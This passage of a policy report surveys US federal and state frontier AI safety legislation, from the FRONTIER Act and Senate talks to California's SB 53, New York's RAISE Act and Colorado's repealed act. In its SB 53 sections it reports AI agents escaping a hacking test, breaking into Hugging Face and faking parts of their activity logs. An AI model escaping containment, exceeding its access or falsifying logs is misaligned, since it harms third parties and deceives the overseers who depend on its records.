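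That margin exaggerates the Senate's opposition to preemption. Cruz voted to remove the ban even though he had promoted it until that night. Once the compromise had collapsed, the ban's supporters had little reason to vote for a provision that was going to lose. The Senate was probably closely divided. Republicans held 53 seats, and four Republican senators had vocally opposed the ban from the beginning. If all 47 members of the Democratic caucus also opposed it, its supporters had 49 votes.

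Blackburn's reason was that the Senate "has proven it cannot legislate on emerging technology", while the states had passed laws. A group of Republican governors also asked congressional leaders to drop the ban. They did not want to give up state laws for federal rules that didn't exist, and their objection had little to do with catastrophic risk.

Republican leaders tried again to pass preemption late in 2025, this time by adding it to the annual defence bill, which members hesitate to vote against. They gave up in December after members of both parties objected, and Trump signed his order against state AI laws that month. After two defeats, supporters of preemption had good reason to offer concessions in exchange for it.

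### The June draft

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, had supported the moratorium. He spent months looking for a Democrat to join him on a preemption bill before he persuaded Lori Trahan of Massachusetts. She wrote that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos had motivated her. On 4 June 2026, two days after Trump's executive order, they published the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft, a text released for comment before a bill is introduced. They argued that AI policy will last only if it is "written by both parties" (DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026)).

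The draft defined a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" of death or injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year would have to publish a framework explaining how they assess and manage such risks, including risks from models they use only internally. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

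The draft also required outside audits. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) explains that the government would need to supervise the auditors because companies pay their own auditors, who would otherwise compete for business by being lenient. Under the draft, CAISI would license auditors, set minimum requirements for their work and revoke the licences of those who fell short. CAISI would get $100 million a year for its new duties, ten times its present budget.

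The audits had a serious weakness. CAISI could penalise a company for failing to hire an auditor or withholding records, but it might have had no power to act if the company ignored the auditor's advice.

In return, the draft would have preempted state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. Laws on the use of AI would have survived, at least in theory. But the draft counted training and fine-tuning as development, and many rules about use can be met only by training a model differently. For example, if a state made chatbot operators responsible for keeping their chatbots from having sexual conversations with children, and an operator couldn't do this reliably without retraining the model, a court might decide that the state was really regulating development.

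Bullock thinks courts would probably take this view, because they have read similar wording in other laws the same way. In 2012 the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain meat because the ban worked as "a command to slaughterhouses", which only the federal government could regulate. On this reading, the draft would displace much more than the state frontier safety laws. It would also stop states from passing new laws on AI development until about 2029, when models may be far more dangerous.

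Bullock calls the draft a true bipartisan compromise, "which means that everyone hates it". On the day it came out, a commission of House Democrats said it "does not meet the enormity of the moment". The AFL-CIO union federation, the American Civil Liberties Union and Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) all opposed its preemption clause. Republicans did not unite behind it either. Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, favoured preemption but said he would look to the Energy and Commerce Committee for a bill, according to Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026). Chip Roy, a conservative from Texas, called preemption a "non-starter" (Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*).

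### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte introduced a revised version of the draft's safety provisions on 23 July as H.R. 9925, the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan among five original cosponsors (Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026)). It divides developers into three tiers, with the money measured over the previous 36 months. Representative Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out what each tier must do. Each one also has the duties of the tiers above it in this table:

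| Developer | Who is covered | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new frontier model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Register; publish and follow a safety framework; have an outside auditor check compliance every year |
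| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Have a licensed organisation assess whether the safety measures are good enough |

A laboratory with $300 million in revenue and $4 billion in spending would have been exempt from the June draft's framework requirement, but it would count as large under the July bill. A laboratory that sold nothing would still be in the lowest tier even if it spent $5 billion, because the test requires both revenue and spending. Such a company could train a very dangerous model for its own use without publishing a safety framework.

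The Commerce Department could raise the thresholds by regulation but could not lower them. If developers learned to build dangerous models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, Congress would have to change the law.

The definition of catastrophic risk kept the thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion. The harm must come from a single incident in which a model helps with a weapon, evades the control of its developer or user, or, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. If a chatbot contributed to 60 suicides over a year, the bill would not count them as a catastrophe because each death would be a separate incident.

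For the largest companies, the bill's annual audit checks whether a company follows its own framework, while the licensed organisation judges whether the framework and the company's other precautions are adequate. The second review matters because a company can fully comply with a bad framework.

The standard for "adequate" is surprisingly permissive, however. In the bill's text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a model's anticipated benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of both. Suppose a model would bring benefits worth $20 billion but also a 1% chance of a disaster costing $1 trillion. The expected loss is

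0.01 × $1 trillion = $10 billion,

so on a simple reading the model passes. Many people would not accept a 1% chance of a trillion-dollar disaster in exchange for a better model. The assessor would also have to estimate the benefits, and the company knows most about those and has every reason to be optimistic.

The bill's strongest power is the emergency order. If the Commerce Secretary finds that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary can suspend or restrict its development, release or internal use. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days. A final order requires a written finding and lasts up to 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only with a new finding. The company can demand a quick hearing where the Secretary must justify the order, and can then go to court.

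Disobeying an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day, or $450 million for one violation that lasted the whole 45 days. Biden's reporting requirement carried a fine of up to $10,000.

The bill would also make these orders the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. This might have changed how the government handled Anthropic's Fable 5 in June, when it used an export control directive without holding a hearing first. A future administration could still claim another reason for acting, such as ordinary export policy.

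The sponsors compromised by narrowing the preemption of state law. The July bill would bar states from placing new duties on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. States could still protect children and regulate how people use AI. The summary from Trahan's office lists no three-year limit, so the narrower preemption may be permanent.

The new bill won over some critics of the June draft. Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that promotes outside auditing of AI companies, called it the "strongest ai safety proposal to date" (Capitol Releases). However, ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objected that the bill still preempted state safeguards and gave whistleblowers no way to report violations.

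### Talks in the Senate

A separate Senate negotiation included more powerful people. John Thune, the majority leader, worked with Cruz and with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. They never published a text, so the best account of their plans is what two Senate aides, a lobbyist and another person familiar with the talks told Reuters, summarised in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

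The bill would impose a duty of care on developers of the most advanced models, requiring them to design the models with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. This could demand more than a duty to publish a safety framework, since a company could describe weak precautions accurately and still breach its duty of care. The government could also block the release of some models it judged unsafe, though developers could challenge the decision in federal court. Like the House bill, this bill would override state AI laws.

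The negotiators disagreed about who would test the models. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to verify and test their models. This is partly a question of state capacity, because a power to block unsafe models is of little use if the government can't tell which ones are unsafe. CAISI has a tiny budget and no permanent head.

By late September the talks had stalled. "We don't yet have bipartisan agreement on that bill", Cruz told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*. He said any markup would have to wait for the lame-duck session between the election and the new Congress. The article appeared early on 29 September, the day Trump signed his voluntary accord with the AI companies, so the accord can't have caused the stall unless senators knew it was coming. It may, however, have given some of them a reason to wait.

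### How far the parties disagree

The best evidence on polarisation in Congress is a survey that Anusha Mathur published at NOTUS in June 2026. Mathur collected members' public statements and AI bills, then classed each member as generally positive about AI, generally critical or mixed. Mathur emailed every member to check the result. Ten gave interviews and 38 more sent statements, and Mathur reclassified some members in response.

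The survey found enough material on 256 of the 535 members. Nearly 70% of the Republicans were positive and less than 15% were critical. Among Democrats, nearly 60% were critical and less than 15% were positive. Members told Mathur that the divide had grown quickly since 2023. Magaziner, the Democrat Pelosi had spoken to, blamed Trump's hands-off approach for much of the change.

These figures are rough because one person sorted the members, and those who talk about AI may have stronger opinions than those who don't. A dozen Democrats were moved out of the critical group after their offices complained that the label was too simple, which cut the critical share of the 134 Democrats surveyed by about nine percentage points.

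The survey did not cover catastrophic risk. A Republican who wanted faster permits for data centres counted as positive about AI, and a Democrat who worried about privacy counted as critical. Both could still agree that developers should test whether their models could help someone make biological weapons. No Republican who spoke to Mathur rejected all regulation.

Voters seem less divided. According to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026), a Quinnipiac poll found that 91% of Americans wanted safety guardrails for AI. If Republicans made up 30% of the sample, at least 70% of them must have agreed, even if every person who did not was a Republican:

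(30 − 9) / 30 = 70%

This suggests that Republican members who oppose all new rules hold views far from those of their own voters. It does not show that those voters want the FRONTIER Act, because "guardrails" can mean almost anything.

Republican politicians also disagree with one another. Tom McClintock of California told NOTUS that "the less government is involved in this, the better." Josh Hawley of Missouri has attacked AI companies, and in 2025 he and a Democrat proposed that developers submit advanced models to the Energy Department for evaluation. Obernolte and Cruz want federal rules that replace state ones, while Roy opposes preemption. Trump has expressed interest in the government taking stakes in AI companies, an idea similar to Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal that the public own half of the largest firms.

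Party conflict over AI also began too late to be the whole explanation. In 2023 and 2024, when AI was still one of the few subjects on which the parties agreed, Congress held forums, appointed a task force and published recommendations, but passed no frontier safety law. One possible explanation is that members saw little urgency before they had seen what models such as Mythos could do. By the time the danger was more obvious, the parties disagreed more about AI.

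Money from the AI industry is another possible cause. Leading the Future, a group of political committees that opposes strict state regulation, raised $125 million in 2025, with backing from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports AI safeguards.

Thomas Massie, a Republican representative who is leaving Congress, thinks political donations let technology companies write their own rules. He doubts that Congress will "ever bite the hand that feeds it". His claim is hard to test because donors give to politicians who already agree with them. NOTUS reported that many Democrats' offices were anxious to avoid the label "critical", although most of the public was worried about AI. Fear of voters does not explain this well, but fear of donors might, which is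 slight evidence for Massie's view. However, some of these Democrats may simply have liked the technology or worried about falling behind China.

### Was preemption the main obstacle?

The reaction to the June draft suggests that its preemption of state laws was a bigger problem than disagreement about the risk. The Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, praised the draft's focus on catastrophic risk and loss of control but opposed the preemption. Bullock considered the draft the best federal framework so far but thought it would do more harm than good because of the state laws it would displace. Bullock expected most of the AI safety community to support the bill, or at least stop opposing it, if the preemption clearly covered only frontier safety laws.

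Tsebelis's model helps explain why. State laws had changed the status quo, so supporters of regulation compared a federal bill with the rules that California, New York and Illinois already had, and with those that other states might soon pass. A federal bill had to be considerably better than nothing to be worth giving up those state rules. Each new state law also gave opponents of state regulation more reason to make concessions to get a federal one.

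The offers made in exchange for preemption improved. The 2025 moratorium would have replaced state laws with almost nothing. A year later Obernolte, who had supported the moratorium, offered audits in exchange for three years of broad preemption. By July he had added emergency orders and narrowed the preemption. Bargaining only partly explains the improvement, because Mythos also changed many minds that spring.

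The July bill is a fair test of the theory because it removed much of what critics disliked about preemption. It gained supporters but had not become law by early December. This suggests that other obstacles were large too, though the test is not conclusive, because the House had little time before the election and the bill still contained a narrower form of preemption. Bullock noted that neither Obernolte nor Trahan appeared to have their party leaders' support for the June draft. In the Senate, where the majority leader was one of the negotiators, the reported dispute was over testing. Trump still opposed a federal statute and could have vetoed one.

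Many Democrats also expected a better deal if they waited. In June, Ted Lieu, a leader of the House Democrats' commission, told Roll Call that the commission would have a framework ready by the end of the year "for when Democrats are in control". A party that expects to win an election in a few months has little reason to accept three years of preemption before then.

The dispute over preemption is partly a disagreement about risk. People who expect AI to become much more dangerous want states to be free to act in 2028, and want strong federal powers in return for giving up that freedom. People who think the danger is modest see the same state laws mainly as paperwork. Preemption was probably the largest obstacle to the June draft, but a bill without it would have lost many of the Republicans who had joined the negotiations to get it.

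### After the midterms

Democrats won both chambers in November 2026. *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026) cites exit polls in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Because the question combined the two subjects, the result does not distinguish voters angry about electricity bills from voters afraid of an AI-enabled pandemic. AI was rarely the main issue in the campaign, according to *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026).

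In January, a Democrat will replace Cruz as chair of the Commerce Committee, and Democrats will decide what reaches the floor of each chamber. Democrats could hold as many as 56 Senate seats, according to a letter from Senator Hickenlooper's office (2026) to the candidates for majority leader. Even then, they would need four Republican votes to end debate on a bill, and 11 to override a veto if every senator voted.

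AI safety has become an issue in that leadership contest. Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, who is challenging Chuck Schumer, wants to require independent evaluations of leading AI companies, make them liable for the harm their products cause, and ban recursive self-improvement that could let AI agents escape human control (Giella (2026), in *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader*). Recursive self-improvement means AI repeatedly making itself more capable. John Hickenlooper of Colorado also wants the Senate to consider such a ban. Schumer's spokesperson promised "comprehensive legislation" and said he had been working with the incoming committee chairs for months.

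The Democrats also disagree about who should write the law. In September, Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico called for a bipartisan Senate select committee on AI (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*), and Hickenlooper proposed one in November. Van Hollen and Elissa Slotkin of Michigan prefer a joint committee of both chambers. Slotkin's model is the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which Congress created in 1946. The atomic energy committee could send bills to the floor of both chambers, a power that joint committees seldom have.

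Whether a new committee could write bills or only hold hearings matters because, as Van Hollen points out, AI falls under every standing committee in the Senate. A committee that could write bills could settle disputes among the existing ones, but their chairs would have to give up some authority. A committee that could only hold hearings would leave the chairs' authority intact, but it might become an excuse for delay. Schumer's 2023 forums produced a list of priorities the next year but no frontier safety law. Hickok and Rotenberg blame him for holding the forums in private. Secrecy is a weak explanation for the lack of a law, though, because Congress has also not passed the FRONTIER Act, whose sponsors published a draft for comment seven weeks before introducing it.

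The new Congress will have the FRONTIER Act, a revised text from Trahan and an outline for a SAFE AI Act to work from. In the House, two Democrats and a Republican are forming a caucus on AI safety.

A stronger Democratic bill would please the party's voters but could struggle to attract four Republican senators. Trump's position is harder to predict. His accord acknowledged that Congress might one day put its terms into law, and he has wanted preemption since 2025. Democrats could offer him partial preemption in return for mandatory testing, but they would have to persuade the unions and safety groups that opposed the trade in June.

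## AI safety laws in California, New York and Colorado

While Congress argued about preempting state AI laws, several states passed their own. By October 2026, California, New York and Illinois had enacted rules for frontier developers, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Colorado passed a broader AI law in 2024, delayed it, and replaced it before it took effect.

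A state bill can be blocked at fewer points than a federal one. None of these four legislatures has an equivalent of the US Senate rule that lets 41 members block a bill, and Democrats held both chambers and the governorship in all four states. The Carnegie Endowment pointed out in 2025 that California also has unusual power over the industry because so many of the largest AI companies are based there.

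The governor was the most important veto player. Overriding a veto in California takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers, and the legislature has not overridden one for decades. In California and New York, the governor used this leverage to get a weaker law than the one the legislature first passed.

### What California gave up

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, written by state senator Scott Wiener. It would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and costing more than $100 million to train. Before training began, a developer would have needed a written safety protocol and the ability to shut the model down completely, according to the text on LegiPlex, a bill-tracking site. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that developers would also have had to determine whether a model could cause mass deaths or cripple infrastructure, and undergo yearly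 outside audits. Eight of California's members of Congress wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom, calling the concerns behind the bill "hypothetical". Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

In his veto message, quoted in KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which "could give the public a false sense of security". That objection can't fully explain the veto, because the law he signed a year later covers much the same models and exempts more of their developers from its main duties. The bill and the law differ more in how much they require developers to do.

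After SB 1047 failed, Newsom commissioned an expert group whose leaders included the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommended a "trust but verify" approach. The state would let companies design their own precautions, because they know most about their models, and would then check their claims. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* suggests that the report encouraged Wiener to turn his next bill, SB 53, into a safety law.

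SB 53 adopted more of the trust than of the verification. It left out the shutdown requirement and the compulsory outside audits. A California Legislature analysis lists further cuts that legislators made to the bill late in the process:

- The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million.
- Developers with revenue below $500 million got lighter reporting duties.
- The ban on false statements no longer covered those that a company made reasonably and in good faith.
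- Some kinds of incident became reportable only if they actually caused harm.

*California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening of SB 53 to lobbying by technology companies. Industry groups opposed the bill or demanded changes, although a California Assembly committee analysis lists Anthropic among the bill's supporters. But Newsom had already vetoed a stricter bill, so Wiener had good reason to cut anything that might prompt another veto, whether or not companies had asked him to. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2025) quotes him as saying that it "does a little, not enough".

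### How New York's governor rewrote the RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. The version it passed applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models. It prohibited them from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

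Governor Kathy Hochul could secure changes to New York's frontier AI act without vetoing it. New York governors often sign a bill on the condition that the legislature will pass agreed changes, called chapter amendments, the next year. Hochul signed the act in December 2025 with a memorandum objecting that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026.

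The amendments replaced the ban on unsafe releases with disclosure duties modelled on California's, and cut the fines by 90%. They also defined large developers by revenue instead of spending on computing. A laboratory that spends heavily on training but sells nothing is therefore exempt from the main duties, as it is under the FRONTIER Act.

Compared with California's law, New York's final law has a much shorter deadline for reporting incidents and higher fines for repeat violations. It also creates an office in the Department of Financial Services that can write further rules, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains. This office could add detail to the law without another vote in the legislature.

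The table compares the two laws with Colorado's original act. California's figures come from the California Legislature's *SB 53*, and New York's deadline and penalties come from Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act, final version | Colorado: 2024 act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; the main duties apply above $500 million in annual revenue | The same compute and revenue thresholds | Developers and users of AI that helps decide matters such as hiring and lending; no compute or revenue threshold |
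| Main duties | Publish and follow a safety framework; publish a report on each new model; report incidents; protect whistleblowers | Publish and follow a safety framework; report incidents | Take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by algorithms; assess the system's impact |
| Reporting deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | 72 hours | 90 days after discovering discrimination |
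| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $20,000 per violation |
| Enforcement | Attorney general; the Office of Emergency Services receives reports | Attorney general; the new financial services office oversees developers | Attorney general |
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Never |

If a company discovers a reportable incident on 1 March 2027, it will have until 4 March to tell New York and until 16 March to tell California.

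### SB 53 and the Hugging Face hack

California's SB 53 had been in force for about six months when OpenAI's agents escaped a test of their hacking ability and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI did not have to report this to the state. An official from the Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold".

The late amendments to SB 53 help explain why. The law covers a loss of control only if it kills or injures someone, and the hack did neither. KQED reports that the law also excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running.

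That exclusion may be narrower than it sounds. SB 53 also requires developers to report when a model deceives them to get around controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, unless the deception occurs in a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI was testing for hacking, and METR, a research nonprofit, found in an independent report that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs. A lawyer could argue that OpenAI should have reported this, although the emergency office evidently disagreed.

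Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the hack. This is plausible because SB 1047 did not make reporting depend on death or injury, though Wiener was running for Congress when he made the claim and has an interest in defending his first bill. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California in August to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

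### Who checks what the companies publish

Under California's SB 53, a company must follow the safety framework it publishes, so a voluntary commitment becomes binding once it is in the framework. But Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that the state has no systematic way to check whether companies comply, and predicted that enforcement would depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

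The Midas Project, a watchdog group, has twice accused OpenAI of violating SB 53, California's AI safety law. The first accusation, in February 2026, concerned GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI disputed it and said that the wording of its framework was ambiguous, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Fortune*. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) describes the second, made in September, which alleged that OpenAI had released its Astra models without publishing risk assessments it had promised, including one on loss of control. Neither accusation is known to have led to a penalty. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said at a hearing in August that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

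The law also gives companies a reason to write vague frameworks, because California can punish a company for breaking its promises but has little power to make it promise more. A company that promises to run a specific test before every release breaks the law if it skips one, but a violation is much harder to prove if the company promised only to "consider appropriate testing".

The state's most serious enforcement so far relies on much older law. On 16 November Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the hack, alleging unfair competition and a public nuisance. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that Bonta wants a court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices, and seeks $2,500 from each of the two defendants for every violation. If a court counted one violation per defendant for each of 80 incidents, the penalty would be

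80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000,

which OpenAI would hardly notice. A court could count violations differently and reach a far larger sum, but an order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more than the money.

According to the complaint, OpenAI told state investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but it disclosed only 27 of these incidents to the public. An ordinary investigation therefore seems to have uncovered much more than SB 53's reporting duty did. Even so, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the state accuses OpenAI of answering its subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. Bonta still has to prove these allegations.

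Outside investigators had less power than the state. OpenAI let METR and another research group, Redwood Research, examine the hack, but limited them to 18 days of activity. OpenAI had noticed irregularities weeks before that period began. The groups also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. An annual audit like the one in SB 1047 might not have prevented the hack, but an auditor with a legal mandate would have had less need to accept such terms.

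California is starting to gain some expertise. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer, sets out how the state should implement SB 53. One of its writers has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, another has gone to Anthropic, and one of the report's advisers has gone to OpenAI. The state is competing with the companies it regulates for a small group of people, and the companies can generally pay more.

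Singer and his colleagues think California needs stronger evaluators and must make sure serious incidents are reported to it. The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* supports SB 53's emphasis on disclosure over government approval. According to the foundation, the state's emergency office will publish anonymised summaries of the incident reports from 2027. These summaries will be very short if few incidents meet the threshold for reporting.

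### Colorado's retreat

Colorado's 2024 act was about discrimination, not catastrophic risk. It required companies to take care to prevent AI from producing unfair decisions about jobs, loans, housing and similar matters. It applied to businesses that used AI as well as those that built it, so it had many more potential opponents than a law on frontier models.

Legislators postponed the act's effective date from February to 30 June 2026, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to stop it on 9 April, and the US Justice Department moved to join the case later that month. On 27 April a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement, according to ComplianceHub.Wiki. The legislature then passed a replacement, SB 26-189, by 34 votes to 1 in the Senate and 57 to 6 in the House. Governor Jared Polis signed it on 14 May.

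Colorado's new act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), it covers automated tools that "materially influence" important decisions about consumers, and requires documentation and disclosure. A person who gets an adverse decision can correct wrong information and, in some cases, ask for a human to reconsider. Morrison Foerster (2026) calls this a lighter-touch regime. The privacy group EPIC complains that the act exempts many industries and that individuals cannot sue, although they could not have sued under the original act either.

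Colorado likely replaced its 2024 act because businesses opposed it and some Democrats doubted that companies could comply. Governor Jared Polis had voiced such doubts when he signed it. The federal lawsuit may have sped up the replacement, but it was not the original cause, because legislators had postponed the act months before the suit was filed. A change of party does not explain the reversal either. Democrats controlled the state throughout, and Robert Rodriguez, a Democratic senator who sponsored the 2024 act, also sponsored its replacement.

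Colorado thus supports the veto-player theory's prediction that a unified government can drop a law as easily as it passes one.

### The federal order against state laws

President Trump's Executive Order 14365, of 11 December 2025, tried to discourage state AI laws without waiting for Congress. It used three main instruments:

1. **Lawsuits.** The Justice Department had to set up an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state laws, and the attorney general created it on 9 January 2026.
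2. **Money.** The Commerce Department had until 11 March to identify "onerous" state laws. States with such laws could lose part of their federal broadband funding, and other agencies had to consider attaching similar conditions to their grants.
3. **A proposal to Congress.** White House advisers had to draft a federal law that would override state ones.

The order's exemptions for state laws on child safety, data-centre infrastructure and the government's own use of AI limit only what the advisers may propose to Congress. The order does not exempt these laws from lawsuits or from the conditions on funding.

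An executive order can't repeal a state law. JD Supra's *Navigating the Emerging Federal-State AI Showdown* notes that state requirements stay in force unless someone successfully challenges them. The order directs the task force to argue that state laws interfere with interstate commerce, conflict with existing federal regulations or are otherwise unlawful. The commerce argument is uncertain because in 2023 the Supreme Court upheld California's rules on how farmers raise pigs for meat sold in the state, although most of those farmers are in other states.

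The Colorado case appears to be the first in which the federal government tried to invalidate a state AI law under the order, according to the law firm Proskauer. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) reports that Colorado's was also the only state law the order named. The Justice Department argued that the act violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, partly because it allowed some discrimination intended to increase diversity. That argument would be of little use against SB 53 or the RAISE Act, which do not regulate discrimination. The suit was still pending in May, after Colorado had repealed the act.

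The order does not seem to have deterred states from regulating frontier models. Hochul signed the RAISE Act about a week later, and Illinois later enacted its own law. The amendments made New York's law more like California's, but Hochul's stated reason for them was that the original duties were too vague.

### How AI becomes a partisan issue in the states

In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff studied state AI laws from 2019 to 2022, before AI was a prominent party issue. They surveyed 129 legislators in 44 states and found broad agreement on general principles. About 65% said it was better to start regulating AI now than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. The parties disagreed much more about methods. Among Democrats, 67% supported formal government regulation, compared with 38% of Republicans, and Republicans were about 31 percentage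 points less likely to support building the government's own AI expertise.

Jacobson and her colleagues then examined four laws to see what sets off party conflict. They identify four triggers:

1. **How legislators define the problem.** An Idaho bill on algorithms that inform bail decisions originally required proof that the tools were free of racial bias. After some legislators denied that there was any bias, its sponsor settled for transparency, and the bill passed with support from both parties.
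2. **Which policy tool they choose.** In 2019 Illinois required employers to get applicants' consent before using AI to assess video interviews, with little controversy. Two years later, some Republicans opposed an amendment that made employers report applicants' race.
3. **Who takes part.** In 2021 insurers and civil rights groups fought over a Colorado bill on insurance pricing, and it passed on a party-line vote. No academics testified. Six testified for a Colorado bill on facial recognition the next year, and some Republicans voted for it.
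4. **Which area of policy the bill belongs to.** The facial recognition bill covered schools as well as the police, so legislators did not treat it purely as a dispute about crime.

The authors call the last tactic "subsystem shopping", meaning that a bill's supporters attach it to whichever policy area gives it the best chance.

These triggers fit the contrast between SB 53 and Colorado's 2024 act fairly well. SB 53 dealt with a new problem, relied mainly on disclosure, followed an expert report and was not part of an old party dispute. Colorado's act was about discrimination, on which the parties already had firm positions. But SB 53 did not win over many Republicans. The California Senate, which had 30 Democrats and 10 Republicans, gave it final approval by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). The Democratic majority, which did not need Republican votes, may have helped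 SB 53 more than avoiding the triggers did.

The study has serious limits. Fewer than 2% of the 7,355 legislators who received the survey answered it, and none of the respondents came from California. Only about 43 were Democrats, so sampling error alone could put a percentage for that party off by 15 points. All four cases ended in a law, so they cannot show how often party conflict kills a bill, and none concerned catastrophic risk.

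According to Jacobson and her colleagues, a 2024 study by Parinandi and colleagues in *Business and Politics* found that single-party control of a state did not seem to explain which states adopted AI laws, while economic conditions such as unemployment and inflation did. Individual legislators' party and ideology nevertheless mattered more and more. The finding on single-party control seems at odds with the fact that Democrats fully controlled all three states with frontier laws, but the study looked at AI legislation in general and came out before any of those laws existed. Its correlations also can't show why a particular state acted. With only three frontier laws, it is hard to tell whether single-party control mattered or whether Democrats happen to govern the states that care most about the issue.

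### One national standard or many state laws

Supporters of a single standard argue that companies should not have to follow 50 different sets of rules. *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), the Justice Department memo that created the task force, quotes Trump's argument that this "patchwork" is especially hard on start-ups. The argument is strong against a law like Colorado's, which applied to ordinary businesses that used AI. It is much weaker against the frontier laws, whose main duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. Those companies can afford lawyers, and many already prepare similar documents for the EU's code of practice.

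A better argument for federal regulation is that the federal government, unlike the states, has secret information about weapons and cyberattacks and can act against a model wherever its developer is based. Ro Khanna, one of the members of Congress who opposed SB 1047, told Mission Local that he did not regret it and still thought the federal government was the better regulator. That would be a good reason to prefer a federal law if there were one. Because there was none in 2024, it was then an argument for having no law on frontier safety at all. The country still had no federal law on it two years later.

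Defenders of state laws reply that states can try out rules before Congress applies them nationwide. Singer and his colleagues hope that California's experience will provide evidence for federal policy. This argument is in tension with the usual answer to complaints about a patchwork of state laws, which is that the states are copying one another. Congress learns less if every state has nearly the same law. Even where New York and California differ, the comparison will be poor because the two laws cover the same few companies, and a company that must report an incident to New York within 72 hours has little reason to wait 15 days before telling California.

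Americans for Responsible Innovation cares more about what a national standard would contain. It opposed making SB 53 the federal standard because nobody would verify what the companies said. A federal law could instead set a minimum and let states pass stricter rules, so states could still act if the federal rules proved too weak. Companies that want a single set of rules would then have less reason to support the federal law.

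## Export controls on AI chips and models

The United States and China have both used existing trade laws to restrict what companies may send abroad, although Congress has passed no law on frontier AI safety and China has no rule that specifically requires tests for catastrophic risks. An export control either bans the export of a product or technology or requires the exporter to get a licence first.

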